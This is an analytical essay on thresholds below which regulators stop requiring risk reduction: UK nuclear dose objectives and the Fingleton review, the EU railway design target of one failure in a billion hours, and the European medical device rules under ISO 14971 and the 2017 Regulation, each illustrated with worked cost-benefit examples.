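### Objectives that followed doses down

HSE's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2006), written while HSE still regulated nuclear sites, lowered the floor for workers set in the 1992 edition. It cut the annual dose objective from 2 mSv to 1 mSv for people who work with radiation, and from 0.5 mSv to 0.1 mSv for other employees on the site. It also reduced the objective for the average dose to a group of workers. The average dose in the industry had fallen by more than a factor of three between 1992 and 2004. ONR states that new estimates of the danger did not prompt the lower objectives, because the estimates had hardly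 changed.

When the floor is lowered as performance improves, a plant keeps less headroom than it would under the fixed floor in the headroom model. Suppose the most exposed worker at a plant received 1.5 mSv in 1992 and 0.6 mSv in 2004. If the objective had stayed at 2 mSv, the plant's headroom below it would have grown from 0.5 to 1.4 mSv. Cutting the objective to 1 mSv reduces the headroom to 0.4 mSv. The cut removes most of the plant's headroom, as a continuous duty to reduce risk is supposed to do.

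But the continuous duty depends at each step on what the next reduction would cost, and a regulator who lowers the line because average doses have fallen does not consider that cost. Some of the fall may have come from cheap measures that every plant can copy, and some from old plants closing or the type of work changing. An operator that expects the line to keep moving also has a reason not to do much better than its competitors, because its results will help set the next objective.

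By contrast, ONR records that the public objective had stayed at 0.02 mSv since 1992. Evidence to the Hinkley Point inquiry suggested that a new plant on an undeveloped site would reach about this dose under the ALARP test anyway. ONR accepted that a less demanding level might be more realistic for sites with several older facilities.

### The ratchet complaint

The Prime Minister announced the taskforce in February 2025 and asked Fingleton, an economist and former head of the Office of Fair Trading, to lead it. He reported that November. The review's chapter on risk opens with the criticism that ALARP has become too strict and "sometimes functions as a ratchet", leading to demands for ever lower risks and doses even where the benefit is negligible or the cost is disproportionate.

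Fingleton traces the ratchet to several habits, one of which is that operators and regulators treat the Basic Safety Objectives as real targets. He blames this on the names and on ONR's statement that the objectives "reflect modern safety standards and expectations". Defenders of the system reply that the objectives are only meant to show inspectors when to stop, and they read the 2014 guidance correctly. But an operator planning a reactor has to guess what an inspector will accept, and the published number looks like the safest guess.

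Good practice can also become more demanding without anyone having to show that the risk has grown. When a new plant goes beyond older designs, its safety case becomes evidence of current good practice, and inspectors and operators may then treat that standard as mandatory for the next plant. Many operators also find it cheaper to add a control than to argue against it, which sets a more demanding example for later operators.

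Two of the review's cases concern the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, which Hitachi-GE put through ONR's design assessment. Its spent fuel pool was on the operating deck, as is normal for the type. Some inspectors challenged this by citing Sizewell B, a different kind of reactor, where operators may lift fuel only 30 cm. One alternative would have needed a ramp structure 230 metres long, in effect a redesign of the whole site. ONR eventually accepted the original design, so the duty didn't require the ramp, but the dispute took a lot of time and money.

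In the other case, Hitachi-GE added high-efficiency filters to the ventilation, which Fingleton says cut the dose by one ten-thousandth of the legal limit. If he means the limit for the public, the cut was 0.0001 mSv a year, which lowers a person's annual risk of death by 5 in a billion. Even if a million people had each benefited that much, the filters would have prevented 0.005 deaths a year, worth £10,000. Fingleton calls the filters expensive but gives neither their price nor the dose before they were installed. Without the earlier dose, we cannot tell whether inspectors were pressing for improvements below the objective, which ONR's guidance did not ask them to do, or whether the company went further than anyone had asked.

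The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, by contrast saved about £94 million and nine months by arguing for proportionate earthquake protection at a new facility. The existing duty evidently allows proportionate measures when an operator is prepared to argue for them. This fits Fingleton's view that timid operators are partly at fault, but it weakens the case that only a lower standard would help.

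The review does not cite its supporting evidence for individual cases, partly to protect the people who gave it. The Construction Index's *Nuclear taskforce calls for regulatory reform* reports that the Nuclear Industry Association, whose members stand to save money, welcomed the review warmly. 39 Essex Chambers' *GOING NUCLEAR*, a barristers' commentary, describes a sharp dispute about the review's wildlife examples, in which critics say the review blames nature protection without examining the developer's own decisions. This dispute is a reason to be careful with case studies that outsiders cannot check, although it is not about ALARP.

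Fingleton's main numerical example is the public objective. He points out that 0.02 mSv is less than a hundredth of the 2.7 mSv that the average person in Britain receives in a year, nearly all of it from natural sources and medicine. A transatlantic flight gives about 0.08 mSv. These comparisons show that the dose is small, which was already clear from the one-in-a-million figure it comes from. But the duty depends on whether reducing the dose further would cost too much, and the comparisons don't show that it would.

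His international comparison also mixes two kinds of figure. British and international bodies recommend that a single source should give a member of the public no more than 0.3 mSv a year, and Canadian and Japanese operators typically plan for a maximum between 0.1 and 0.3 mSv. These figures are dose constraints, which are upper bounds for planning, and operators are expected to get as far below them as is reasonably achievable. The British objective marks the point where inspectors stop asking for more. A Canadian plant with a constraint of 0.3 mSv could therefore end up with a dose of 0.02 mSv without anyone applying a stricter rule. The comparison works only if British operators treat the objective as a maximum, a habit Fingleton wants to break.

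Directly after discussing doses to both workers and the public, he says that the targets "have also been lowered over time". The workers' objectives were lowered in 2006, but the 0.02 mSv figure, his main example of excess, had not changed for more than thirty years.

### Recommendation 6 and the safe harbour

Fingleton wanted the government, not the regulators, to decide what risks from nuclear power are tolerable, because the answer depends on how society values the activity. Under Recommendation 6, ministers would then direct ONR and the Environment Agency on how to use the definition. Both would have to deem risks at or below broadly acceptable levels ALARP "unless there are strong and compelling reasons to the contrary". The taskforce considered a safe harbour but preferred a direction because it thought this would establish the right presumptions.

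A safe harbour and the direction are hard to tell apart in an ordinary case. Suppose the government sets the broadly acceptable dose at 0.1 mSv a year, and a nuclear site exposes each of its 1,000 nearest neighbours to 0.08 mSv a year. A shielding wall costing £1,500 a year would halve that dose. On the slope of 5% per sievert, the wall would prevent 0.002 deaths a year, worth £4,000 at £2 million per death. Under the present duty the operator must build the wall, even without any weighting towards safety. It could refuse under a safe harbour, and also under the direction unless ONR found a strong and compelling reason to insist.

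The outcome depends on whether a measure that costs less than half of what it is worth supplies such a reason. The review gives no examples. If a favourable cost comparison is enough, the direction mainly shifts the job of making the argument from the operator to the inspector. But the recommendation is meant to stop regulators pursuing small gains where risk is already very low, and "strong and compelling" is an odd way to describe a saving of £2,500 a year. The more natural reading is that ONR would not require the wall.

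A second difference is that the direction would bind regulators but not the courts. The 1974 Act would still impose a duty with no lower limit, so a court could in principle convict an operator whose risk was below the line. But ONR could hardly prosecute an operator it had been required to treat as compliant. The direction would also go further than the 2014 guidance, under which an inspector "need not seek" an improvement but does not have to decide whether the operator has complied. An inspector who deemed the risk ALARP would be deciding that the operator had complied.

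That decision could matter most when an operator wants to remove a safeguard, for which HSE's guidance required a fresh cost test. If an operator let a shield decay until the dose rose from 0.02 to 0.1 mSv, ONR would still have to deem the new dose ALARP, even if each step of the increase would have failed that test. ONR could avoid this by treating the removal of a working safeguard as a compelling reason in itself, but it is uncertain how far that exception extends.

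### Recommendation 8 and the price of safety

Recommendation 8 deals with the cost test at all levels of risk. Fingleton reports that in practice a nuclear operator at a BSL must show that a measure's cost exceeds its benefit by a factor of 10 before refusing it, and that the factor falls to 1 at the BSO. He cites Lord Mance's remark in Baker as evidence that the case law on gross disproportion is inconsistent, and acknowledges disagreement about whether the remark is binding. He proposes regulations that would replace the gross disproportion test with a test of what is "proportionate".

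On those figures, the change would have its largest effect on plants near the upper limit. If a measure there is worth £2,000 a year, an operator may now have to spend up to £20,000 on it, but under a plain comparison of cost and benefit it would have to spend no more than £2,000. At the objective, the factor is already 1, so the change would alter very little by itself. Below the objective, Recommendation 6 would in effect reduce the factor to zero in most cases.

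The proposed regulations would list factors to consider. Some are familiar, such as the likelihood of harm, the number of people who might suffer it, and the cost and difficulty of the measure. One of the bigger changes is that the list would include any relevant policy guidance from the Secretary of State or the regulator. If that guidance set a broadly acceptable level of risk below which operators need do nothing more, a court would have to take account of it when deciding whether an operator had broken the law. That threshold, which began as advice to inspectors, could then become part of the legal duty.

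The other is whether a measure might prevent or reduce a desirable activity. Fingleton's reason is that delaying a nuclear plant also harms people. One reactor at Hinkley Point C should generate about 12 terawatt-hours a year, and by his estimate that could avoid 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions from gas, along with the illness that burning gas causes. Regulators cannot count such benefits when they decide individual cases. This is a serious argument against costly safety measures that delay a reactor, but it does not support a floor. The £1,500 wall would not delay the reactor, so the public would benefit from having both the wall and the electricity.

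### The government's panel

The Chancellor accepted the principle of all 47 recommendations at the November 2025 Budget. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) gave the detailed reply the following March. On Recommendation 6, it said ministers would convene an independent expert panel, but it did not promise a direction. The panel would examine how the nuclear sector applies the tolerability framework, define the framework's terms for nuclear use, and "clarify the expectations for risks below the broadly acceptable region". Ministers asked it to report by June 2026. Regulators would then "consider and implement as appropriate" the panel's advice, and ministers would take further action if this did not achieve what the taskforce intended.

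The government kept the legal dose limits, the linear no-threshold model and the framework itself outside the panel's remit. It says that the 0.02 mSv figure leads regulators to impose upgrades "where there are no health benefits". Under the linear no-threshold model, however, every reduction in dose has some health benefit, although it may be far too small to justify the cost. The government's argument would have been stronger if it had objected only to the cost. It also calls 0.02 mSv a "radiation dose target for the public", a reading that ONR rejects in its guidance and Fingleton deplores.

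On gross disproportion, ministers were more cautious than the taskforce. They committed to defining the term in legislation, which need not mean abolishing it, and to consulting by the summer on options that would maintain the present level of protection. They hoped to finalise any changes before the end of 2026. A definition might help, because ministers' own summary of the case law swaps cost and benefit in the Edwards test. In their version, operators take a measure as long as its benefit is not grossly disproportionate to its cost.

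### Regulatory Focus Levels

On 27 July 2026, ONR published a draft of its new principles, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026). In an accompanying consultation document, ONR (2026) explained that it would replace numerical targets with "risk indicators" and Basic Safety Objectives with Regulatory Focus Levels (RFLs). In the draft, ONR describes RFLs as guidance on where inspectors should direct their attention and says that nobody should view them as "targets or objectives". Operators may choose their own measures of risk.

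The change of name answers Fingleton's complaint about the old one. The draft also gives inspectors a firmer instruction. They "should not" seek improvements below the objective, whereas in 2014 they "need not". An inspector who noticed a cheap and useful measure at a plant below the objective could have asked for it under the 2014 guidance, but would go against the draft by doing so.

The passage on Regulatory Focus Levels omits the 2014 sentence that denied operators the option of stopping. ONR has kept the principle behind that sentence. Elsewhere, the draft restates the duty in the 1974 Act without any lower limit, and one of ONR's fundamental principles still requires the highest level of safety that is reasonably practicable. But an operator who reads only the passage on Regulatory Focus Levels will no longer see the warning. In the consultation document, ONR says it would not normally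 devote attention to such low risks "even if some further reduction were technically possible". Many technically possible reductions are not reasonably practicable, so this wording leaves out the harder case, where a further reduction is reasonably practicable.

ONR's policy applies only if the estimate of risk is credible, and inspectors should still assess the level of risk and the basis of the operator's arguments. So if a plant's risk rises while the operator relies on an old calculation, inspectors have something to question. This makes the floor safer than one that also excused the operator from analysis.

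Several of the numbers would change too. The table compares the objectives of the 2014 edition with the levels in the draft.

| What the figure covers | 2014 objective | 2026 draft level |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly dose to a person off the site in normal operation | 0.02 mSv | 0.1 mSv |
| Yearly dose to an employee who does not work with radiation | 0.1 mSv | 0.5 mSv |
| Dose to a person off the site from a fault that the design must withstand | 0.01 mSv | 0.1 mSv |
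| Dose to a person on the site from such a fault | 0.1 mSv | 0.5 mSv |
| Yearly risk that an accident kills a given person | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Yearly risk of an accident that kills 100 or more | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |

On the slope of 5% per sievert, a public dose of 0.1 mSv carries a yearly risk of 5 in a million. ONR chose the figure by looking at potential doses around existing sites and modern designs, and at how accurately anyone can measure them. It judged that 0.1 mSv was a proportionate place for inspectors to stop, not that the risk was negligible. It also considered the figure compatible with the separate duty in radiation law to restrict exposure as far as is reasonably practicable.

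The draft therefore has two different lower lines. ONR defines the Regulatory Focus Level as the boundary between the tolerable and broadly acceptable regions, and repeats HSE's figure of 1 in a million for that boundary. The level for accidents matches that figure, but the level for routine public doses is five times higher. Either ONR thinks the broadly acceptable region extends further for routine radiation than for accidents, or its inspectors will now stop their scrutiny inside the tolerable region, where HSE's framework expects the operator to show that the risk is ALARP. They already do so for radiation workers, though ONR at least explained that discrepancy in 2014.

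For employees who don't work with radiation, the new level of 0.5 mSv returns to the 1992 figure that HSE abandoned in 2006. ONR does not present this as a reversal. It reasons from the code of practice for the radiation regulations, which expects employers to make doses above 1 mSv unlikely for these workers, and sets the level at half of that. On the 4% slope for workers, the risk at this level rises from 4 to 20 in a million.

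At the site with the £1,500 wall, the neighbours' dose of 0.08 mSv is above the 2014 objective, so an inspector has good reason to ask for the wall. Under the draft's change for the public, the inspector should not pursue it. The operator would still have a duty to build the wall, because ONR would not have declared the risk ALARP, as it would under Recommendation 6, but probably nobody would enforce that duty. A site could also let its neighbours' dose rise from 0.02 to 0.1 mSv before inspectors took an interest in reducing it. For 1,000 neighbours, that rise would mean an extra 0.004 deaths a year, or one every 250 years.

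Other controls would limit how much of that room an operator could use. ONR regulates the radiation that reaches people directly from a site, while the environment agencies in England, Scotland and Wales control radioactive discharges through permits. An operator that wanted to release more into the air or a river would still have to satisfy those agencies, because ONR's decision to focus its attention elsewhere would not relax a permit. This is one reason Fingleton wanted ministers to direct the Environment Agency as well as ONR.

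ONR has raised the doses it considers too small for its attention in everyday operation and in the less serious faults, but it has not moved the line for accidents that kill 100 or more people.

ONR asked for comments by 18 September 2026, including on whether the higher levels make the regulation of very low doses more proportionate. It plans to publish the final principles by the end of the year. The numbers may change again before then or soon afterwards, because ONR intends to update the risk framework when it has the findings of the government's panel. Those findings were due in June, and ONR was still waiting for them on 27 July.

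## European railways: a failure rate below which no further reduction is required

ONR tells its inspectors where to stop pressing for improvements, but a nuclear operator's duty to reduce risk continues below that level. Under European law, the duty ends at a set failure rate for one class of railway equipment. For example, a fault in an electronic signalling system could show a driver a clear line when another train is blocking it. Once the designer has shown that this failure happens at most once in a billion operating hours, the law does not require any further reduction in the risk.

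The rule is part of the Common Safety Method for risk evaluation and assessment, which railway companies must follow when they make a significant change to their equipment, operations or organisation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) sets out the method, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1136* (2015) gave the failure-rate rule its present wording. The method also has a broadly acceptable category, but does not define it by a number such as HSE's one in a million.

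The Commission wanted to open up the rail market as well as keep railways safe. Dacre and Lane (2014), who both worked for the British rail industry's safety body, the Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), explain in *Managing Change* that the method is meant to stop countries from using safety as a "virtuous barrier" against newcomers. An authority that can always ask for one more precaution can keep a foreign manufacturer's train out for years. Under the method, a safety assessment from one country should be accepted in another if the system will run under the same conditions and both countries apply equivalent criteria. Opening the market is therefore a reason to set a point below which no further reduction is required, even where the remaining risk is not negligible.

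### A floor with the reasonableness test inside it

A company that proposes a change must identify every reasonably foreseeable hazard and sort them by estimated risk. Experts may classify a hazard's risk as broadly acceptable when it is so low that no further safety measure would be reasonable. Such hazards "need not be analysed further", but the company must still enter them in its hazard record and justify the classification so that an independent assessor can check it.

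That definition gives a company no headroom if its experts apply it correctly. A continuous duty requires only the measures that pass the cost test, and a hazard is broadly acceptable only if no available measure passes it, so the company would have owed nothing anyway. In the headroom model, a plant whose risk had reached the floor could refuse a £15,000 alarm that passed the test, whereas under the railway definition the hazard would not be broadly acceptable while that alarm was available.

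The match is exact only if "reasonable" means the same as "reasonably practicable". The Commission did not define "reasonable" here. If a country took it to mean a comparison of cost and benefit with no weighting towards safety, its experts could set aside some hazards for which HSE would still expect a safety measure.

In practice, experts have to judge that no measure is reasonable before doing the analysis that the classification lets them skip, so they may overlook a cheap device that a proper study would have found. The category therefore still sets a level of risk below which further analysis isn't required, and its safety depends on the experts' initial judgement. The hazard record helps somewhat, because the company must enter any safety measures it notices while identifying hazards and can revisit an entry when new accident data arrive.

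Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, thinks companies are unlikely to screen out many hazards as broadly acceptable. Its *Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment* (2024) gives as examples a meteorite strike, which a railway has no feasible way to prevent, and a paper cut, which does too little harm to justify a precaution.

### The cap on the sum of small risks

When experts classify hazards as broadly acceptable, they must take into account that the risks from all such hazards together do not exceed "a defined proportion of the overall risk". Without this condition, many small risks could add up to a large one that nobody had examined.

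Suppose a company's experts set aside any hazard that adds less than 1 in a million to a regular passenger's yearly risk of death. A large project has 200 such hazards, each adding 0.9 in a million. Together they add 180 in a million, nearly twice HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. If the project's other hazards add 20 in a million, the overall risk is 200 in a million. With a cap of 10% of the overall risk, the experts may leave only 20 in a million unanalysed, so they can set aside 22 of the small hazards and have to analyse the other 178.

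Adding up hazards can be worthwhile even if no measure is reasonable for any single hazard, because one measure often acts on many hazards at once. Suppose 1,000 passengers bear these risks, and an inspection system costing £50,000 a year would halve all 200 of them. For a single hazard, the system prevents 0.00045 deaths a year, worth £900 at £2 million per death. Across all 200, it prevents 0.09 deaths a year, worth £180,000. An expert who assessed the hazards one at a time would reject the system for each of them, although its total benefit is more than three times its cost. Dacre and Lane report that the British industry judges a control by its overall effect on all the relevant hazards, which avoids this mistake as long as someone looks at the hazards together.

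The cap also makes it less useful for a company to divide one serious hazard into twenty minor ones. The Commission included a similar safeguard at the start of the procedure, when a company decides whether a change is significant enough for the full method. The company must count recent safety-related changes that it judged insignificant, and the Office of Rail and Road forbids splitting a significant change into smaller ones to avoid the process. Otherwise a company could gradually use up a safety margin through changes too small to trigger an assessment. The independent assessor can't challenge the company's decision on significance, although the regulator may check how the company reached it.

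The Commission gave no figure for the "defined proportion" and did not say who should set it. Because the cap is a share of the total, it also allows more unexamined risk in a dangerous system than in a safe one. At 10%, a system with an overall risk of 1,000 in a million could have 100 in a million in the broadly acceptable category. But unlike a fixed floor, the allowance shrinks as the company deals with its larger risks. If the overall risk in the earlier example fell from 200 to 100 in a million, the experts could leave only 10 in a million unanalysed and would have to go back to hazards they had set aside.

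### One failure in a billion hours

For hazards that are not broadly acceptable, a company can show that the risk is acceptable by following a recognised code of practice, by matching a comparable system already in use, or by estimating the risk explicitly. A company that follows a code of practice covering the hazard need not analyse the risk further. Matching a comparable system gives similar relief, but only if that system would still qualify for approval today, so a system that serves as a reference now may no longer serve as one if standards rise.

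The failure-rate rule applies when a company estimates the risk explicitly. The Commission set two "harmonised design targets" for functions whose failure could cause an accident without anything else going wrong. If the accident would typically affect many people and kill several, the risk "does not have to be reduced further" once the function fails at most once in a billion operating hours. If it would affect very few people and kill at least one, the limit is one failure in 10 million hours. Neither target depends on whether a further measure would be reasonable, so a designer who has met the target can refuse an improvement that costs nothing without breaching the method.

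The targets cover electrical, electronic and programmable systems. Companies may not use them for purely mechanical parts or as an overall target for a national railway. They are "the most demanding design targets that can be required for mutual recognition", so they limit what an authority can ask of a foreign supplier. A country may demand more through a formally notified national rule if it must do so to maintain its existing level of safety. A company may use a weaker target if it can show that existing safety will not suffer, or that barriers outside the system make up the difference.

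The Commission's 2015 preamble does not explain why it chose one in a billion. The figure is older than the amendment, since RSSB's *Guidance on Risk Evaluation and Risk Acceptance* (2013), written for an earlier version of the method, has an appendix on applying it. In aviation the same number has a derivation. *Regulatory Article 1230*, a British military aviation rule, refers to studies of past accidents that found about one crash from technical causes in every 10 million flying hours. A large commercial aircraft has roughly 100 failure conditions that could cause such a crash. Dividing the total equally gives each condition

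10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

Railway engineers may have borrowed the figure from aviation, but the Commission does not say so. The aviation calculation starts from a total for the whole aircraft and divides it among the failure conditions, whereas the railway target applies to each function separately and doesn't limit how many functions a train may have. The cap on the sum of small risks doesn't limit the combined risk from these functions, because it covers only hazards that experts have judged broadly acceptable.

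The table shows what the targets allow if each train runs for 5,000 hours a year.

| Functions exactly at the target | Failures a year, one train | Failures a year, fleet of 1,000 trains |
|---|---|---|
| One, able to cause a catastrophic accident | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Twenty, each able to cause a catastrophic accident | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 |
| One, able to kill a very small number of people | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2 |

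Not every failure will cause an accident, so these are upper estimates of the accident rate. A passenger who spends 500 hours a year on such trains has a 10 in a million chance of being aboard when one of the twenty functions fails. If every failure caused a crash that killed a fifth of those on board, the passenger's yearly risk of death would be 2 in a million, twice HSE's guideline, even though every function met its target.

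For a fleet, the floor can also remove the requirement to take measures that are well worth taking. Suppose each failure of a single function caused a crash that killed 20 people. A fleet that just met the target would have 0.1 deaths a year from this cause. A software correction that halved the failure rate would be worth £100,000 a year. If it cost £10,000, a continuous duty would require it, but the design target would not. For a single train, the same correction would be worth only £100 a year and would fail the cost test anyway.

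The weaker target allows even more risk. If each failure killed one person, a function that failed once in 10 million hours would cause 0.5 deaths a year across the fleet, and preventing them would be worth £1 million a year. The two targets allow the same number of expected deaths only if the catastrophic accident kills 100 times as many people as the smaller one.

Nobody can practically confirm a rate of one failure in a billion hours from experience, because even this fleet would need 200 years to run that long. The Office of Rail and Road therefore says that service history alone is unlikely to prove that such a system is safe enough. Besides showing by calculation that the system meets the rate, the company must use quality processes from recognised standards to control systematic faults, which are mistakes in specification, design, manufacture or maintenance. It must also record the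 conditions under which others can safely build the system into a railway.

An independent assessor reviews that case, but the company normally appoints the assessor and may reject the assessor's conclusions if it records why. A national authority may then ask for more checks only if it can demonstrate a substantial safety risk. The Commission also requires estimates to be robust enough that minor changes in the assumptions do not significantly change the requirements. That is hard to achieve near the threshold, where raising an estimate from 0.9 to 1.1 failures in a billion hours restores the duty to reduce the risk.

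### The continuous duty on British railways

Britain kept the method and its design targets after leaving the European Union. It also kept the 1974 Act, which sets no failure rate at which the duty to reduce risk ends. In its guidance, the Office of Rail and Road tells companies that estimate risks explicitly to reduce them so far as is reasonably practicable. In the next paragraph, it repeats that a risk at the design target does not have to be reduced further. It does not explain in either paragraph what a company should do about the £10,000 software correction.

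The regulator is clearer about the duty to assess risk, which is separate from the duty to reduce it. It says that an assessment under the method should also satisfy the domestic rules requiring a "suitable and sufficient" one, and that a court would probably agree. It took the same position in *Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment* (Office of Rail and Road, 2018), when European law still overrode any conflicting national law.

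The regulator also warns that the method does not replace other domestic safety obligations, which suggests that the operator would still have to install the correction. But once a company has applied the method properly, the regulator "will not normally require further evidence" that the remaining risk is acceptable. The result is probably similar to that in nuclear regulation, where the duty still applies but the regulator seldom enforces it.

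RSSB's *Taking Safe Decisions*, which records the British industry's consensus, suggests when to use each rule. In Dacre and Lane's summary, companies that estimate a risk explicitly generally use the British test unless they need other countries to recognise the result. The continuous duty would then apply to domestic projects and the numerical criteria to products that cross borders. Dacre and Lane wrote before the 2015 amendment, which on its face requires designers of electronic systems to use the numerical targets whether or not they want recognition abroad. The EU has not accepted British assessors' reports since Britain left, so the original reason for limiting what an authority can demand has largely disappeared for British projects.

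The industry guide also does not treat HSE's lower line as an exemption from the duty to reduce risk. Network Rail Consulting's *Taking Safe Decisions*, a summary of the guide, describes the tolerability framework as a conceptual aid for regulators, which the 1974 Act does not require companies to apply.

The two rules are easiest to reconcile if the target applies to design and the continuous duty applies to operation. The Commission changed the name from "risk acceptance criteria" to "design targets" to distinguish failures of technical systems from operational risks and from the railway's overall risk. On this reading, a manufacturer that reaches one in a billion has met the method's requirement, but an operator that learns of a cheap correction must still install it. However, the manufacturer probably knows the most about possible corrections, and the method gives it no reason to look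 for them.

The continuous duty also makes it hard for a British operator to justify letting equipment that is better than the target get worse. Under the European rule alone, a system that fails once in 10 billion hours could fail ten times as often and still be acceptable. But Gilmartin, writing for RSSB in *Is there a balance between safety and costs?*, says it is "extremely hard to justify making safety worse" to save money.

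The British rules may soon change. In an April 2026 note to its *Guidance on the Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment*, RSSB said it planned to review the guidance again towards the end of the year, after the release of an updated regulation.

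## European medical devices: the exemption for negligible risks removed

Until July 2012, European manufacturers of medical devices could disregard risks they considered negligible under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of devices from syringes to pacemakers. The 2007 edition applied the ALARP idea to larger risks and set no figure for an acceptable risk, leaving that decision to the manufacturer. A checklist in Medical Device Quality's *EN ISO 14971:2012 Impact Assessment* (2012) describes a company procedure with three zones, "broadly acceptable", "tolerable" and "intolerable", which requires no reduction in the lowest. HSE's framework has the same three zones, but under it the duty to reduce risk continues even in the lowest.

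The standard was not law, but when a company follows a standard that the EU has recognised, the authorities presume that the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers. For most devices, those requirements were in Directive 93/42/EEC of 1993. In October 2010, a broad majority in a regular review favoured keeping the standard unchanged. A month later, the European Commission formally objected that the standard did not match the directives.

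The European standards body, CEN, responded with a new edition, *EN ISO 14971:2012* (2012). CEN kept every rule of the international text and added annexes listing seven "content deviations", where following the standard might not satisfy the directives. Team-NB (2013), the association of the notified bodies that certify devices, records that the new edition replaced the old one on 31 July 2012 and made it obsolete the same day.

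### What the annexes ruled out

CEN noted that under the standard "the manufacturer may discard negligible risks". But the directive required manufacturers to reduce all risks as much as possible, "regardless of their dimension", and to balance them all together against the benefit of the device. Balancing the risks together also partly serves the same purpose as the railway cap on small risks.

Another deviation was that ALARP, as CEN wrote, "contains an element of economic consideration", whereas the directive required risks to be reduced "as far as possible" regardless of cost. Manufacturers and notified bodies therefore "may not apply the ALARP concept with regard to economic considerations".

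CEN rejected both the British cost test and the exemption for negligible risks. On CEN's reading, the multiplier k in the headroom model is infinite, so a manufacturer must make any real reduction in risk, whatever it costs. The Commission could have objected only to the exemption.

Other deviations stopped manufacturers from getting around these two. A manufacturer could not apply its own threshold of acceptability before reducing its risks. It could not stop after making the design safer if a protective device would improve safety further, and it could not count a warning to users as a reduction in risk. *ISO 14971:2012 (Anhang ZA)*, by the German consultancy Johner Institute, explains that a manufacturer could still have a threshold below which it accepted risks it had already reduced, but not one below which it did nothing to reduce them.

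BSI, one of the notified bodies, reminded manufacturers that the directives had not changed. Some companies' procedures already complied. If the Commission's reading was right, the exemption had never been lawful. According to BONEZONE's trade article *How Far is “Possible” for Risk Management?*, the exemption survived in the United States and Canada, where regulators had recognised the 2007 version of the standard. A company selling the same pump in Canada and Germany could therefore discard a negligible risk only for the Canadian market.

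### The certifiers' threshold

Manufacturers objected that they no longer knew when to stop reducing risk. Pharma IQ's *What Does Annex Z of EN/ISO 14971*, an interview with standards managers at Medtronic and Philips, describes controversy and confusion over the new annexes. In response, notified bodies and industry negotiated the Notified Bodies Recommendation Group's *Consensus Paper for the Interpretation and Application of Annexes Z* (2014). Of the working group's 18 members, 12 came from manufacturers or their trade associations.

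The group assumed that "risk" in the directives meant what the standard called "unacceptable risk". On that assumption alone, manufacturers would again have no duty to reduce a risk that was already acceptable. The group also told manufacturers to consider a risk acceptable if death or serious deterioration of health is "unlikely to occur", but it did not say how unlikely. Read literally, this test would also exempt a device that often causes minor burns.

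For larger risks, the group let manufacturers choose an "end-point" at which to stop reducing the risk, preferably one based on a recognised standard for that type of device. A standard used this way is close to a safe harbour. Manufacturers could also stop when further measures would not improve safety. This was the only one of the group's end-points that CEN's annexes had clearly allowed.

The group's economic argument was better. Under the 1993 directive's preamble, references to reducing risk had to take account of "technical and economical considerations compatible with a high level of protection", but CEN had left no room for economics. The group also warned that unlimited risk reduction could make devices too expensive for many patients. These points support some kind of cost test, but they do not justify ignoring a risthat a manufacturer could reduce for almost nothing. Yet the group's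 recommendations supported the threshold more than the cost test. The group told companies not to trade safety against "business perspectives", and let them stop reducing a risk once it was acceptable.

The Commission did not accept the consensus paper. But people from the bodies that certify devices had helped write it, and it told auditors to check whether manufacturers had reduced risks to an acceptable level "in the sense of this guidance paper". A company that followed it could therefore reasonably expect to pass an audit. BSI had earlier planned a stricter check, telling manufacturers in a notice that it would ask whether they had weighed benefit against risk for all risks. Under the consensus paper, a manufacturer did this separately only for risks that remained unacceptable, and then once for the device as a whole.

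The Notified Bodies Recommendation Group expected manufacturers to document every hazard they identified, with its estimated risk and controls, even when the risk was low enough that they did not have to reduce it further. A company could therefore pay to document a negligible hazard without making the patient any safer.

### Stopping where the patient would lose

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), which replaced the directive and took effect in May 2021, settled part of the dispute. Under Annex I, reducing risks as far as possible means reducing them "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio", so a manufacturer may stop when further reduction would do the patient more harm than good. The annex's general requirements on risk oblige manufacturers to minimise "all known and foreseeable risks", with no exemption for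 negligible risks and no mention of cost.

One example is an infusion pump, which delivers a drug into a vein at a set rate. If the tube becomes blocked, an alarm calls a nurse. A more sensitive alarm catches more blockages but also gives more false alarms. Staff who hear many false alarms respond more slowly, an effect hospitals call alarm fatigue.

Take an imaginary model of pump that hospitals use for 100 million infusions a year. In 100 of them a blockage will injure the patient unless the alarm detects it and a nurse responds in time. If the alarm detects a share d of the blockages and nurses answer a share a of those alarms in time, the number of injuries is

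100 × (1 − d × a).

| Alarm sensitivity | Blockages detected (d) | Alarms answered in time (a) | Injuries a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 98% | 21.6 |
| Medium | 90% | 95% | 14.5 |
| High | 96% | 90% | 13.6 |
| Maximum | 99% | 80% | 20.8 |

At low sensitivity, the risk is about 0.2 injuries per million infusions. If the manufacturer had set its own limit for negligible risks at one in a million, it could have kept this setting under the 2007 standard. If the change does not harm treatment, the Regulation requires the manufacturer to switch to medium sensitivity, which prevents about seven injuries a year.

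It must do so even if the better sensor costs £5 million a year. If preventing an injury is worth £200,000, the improvement is worth £1.42 million, so the manufacturer could refuse it under the British test of reasonable practicability even with a proportion factor of 3.

Maximum sensitivity can be ruled out because it does not reduce risk: alarm fatigue raises the number of injuries from 13.6 to 20.8. A manufacturer needs the benefit-risk clause only when a measure reduces one harm but makes the treatment work less well. Suppose the pump stops delivering the drug whenever the alarm sounds, and the extra interruptions at high sensitivity make treatment fail in three more patients a year than at medium. Moving from medium to high then prevents about one injury and causes three failed treatments. If a failed treatment is as bad as an injury, the manufacturer should stop at medium.

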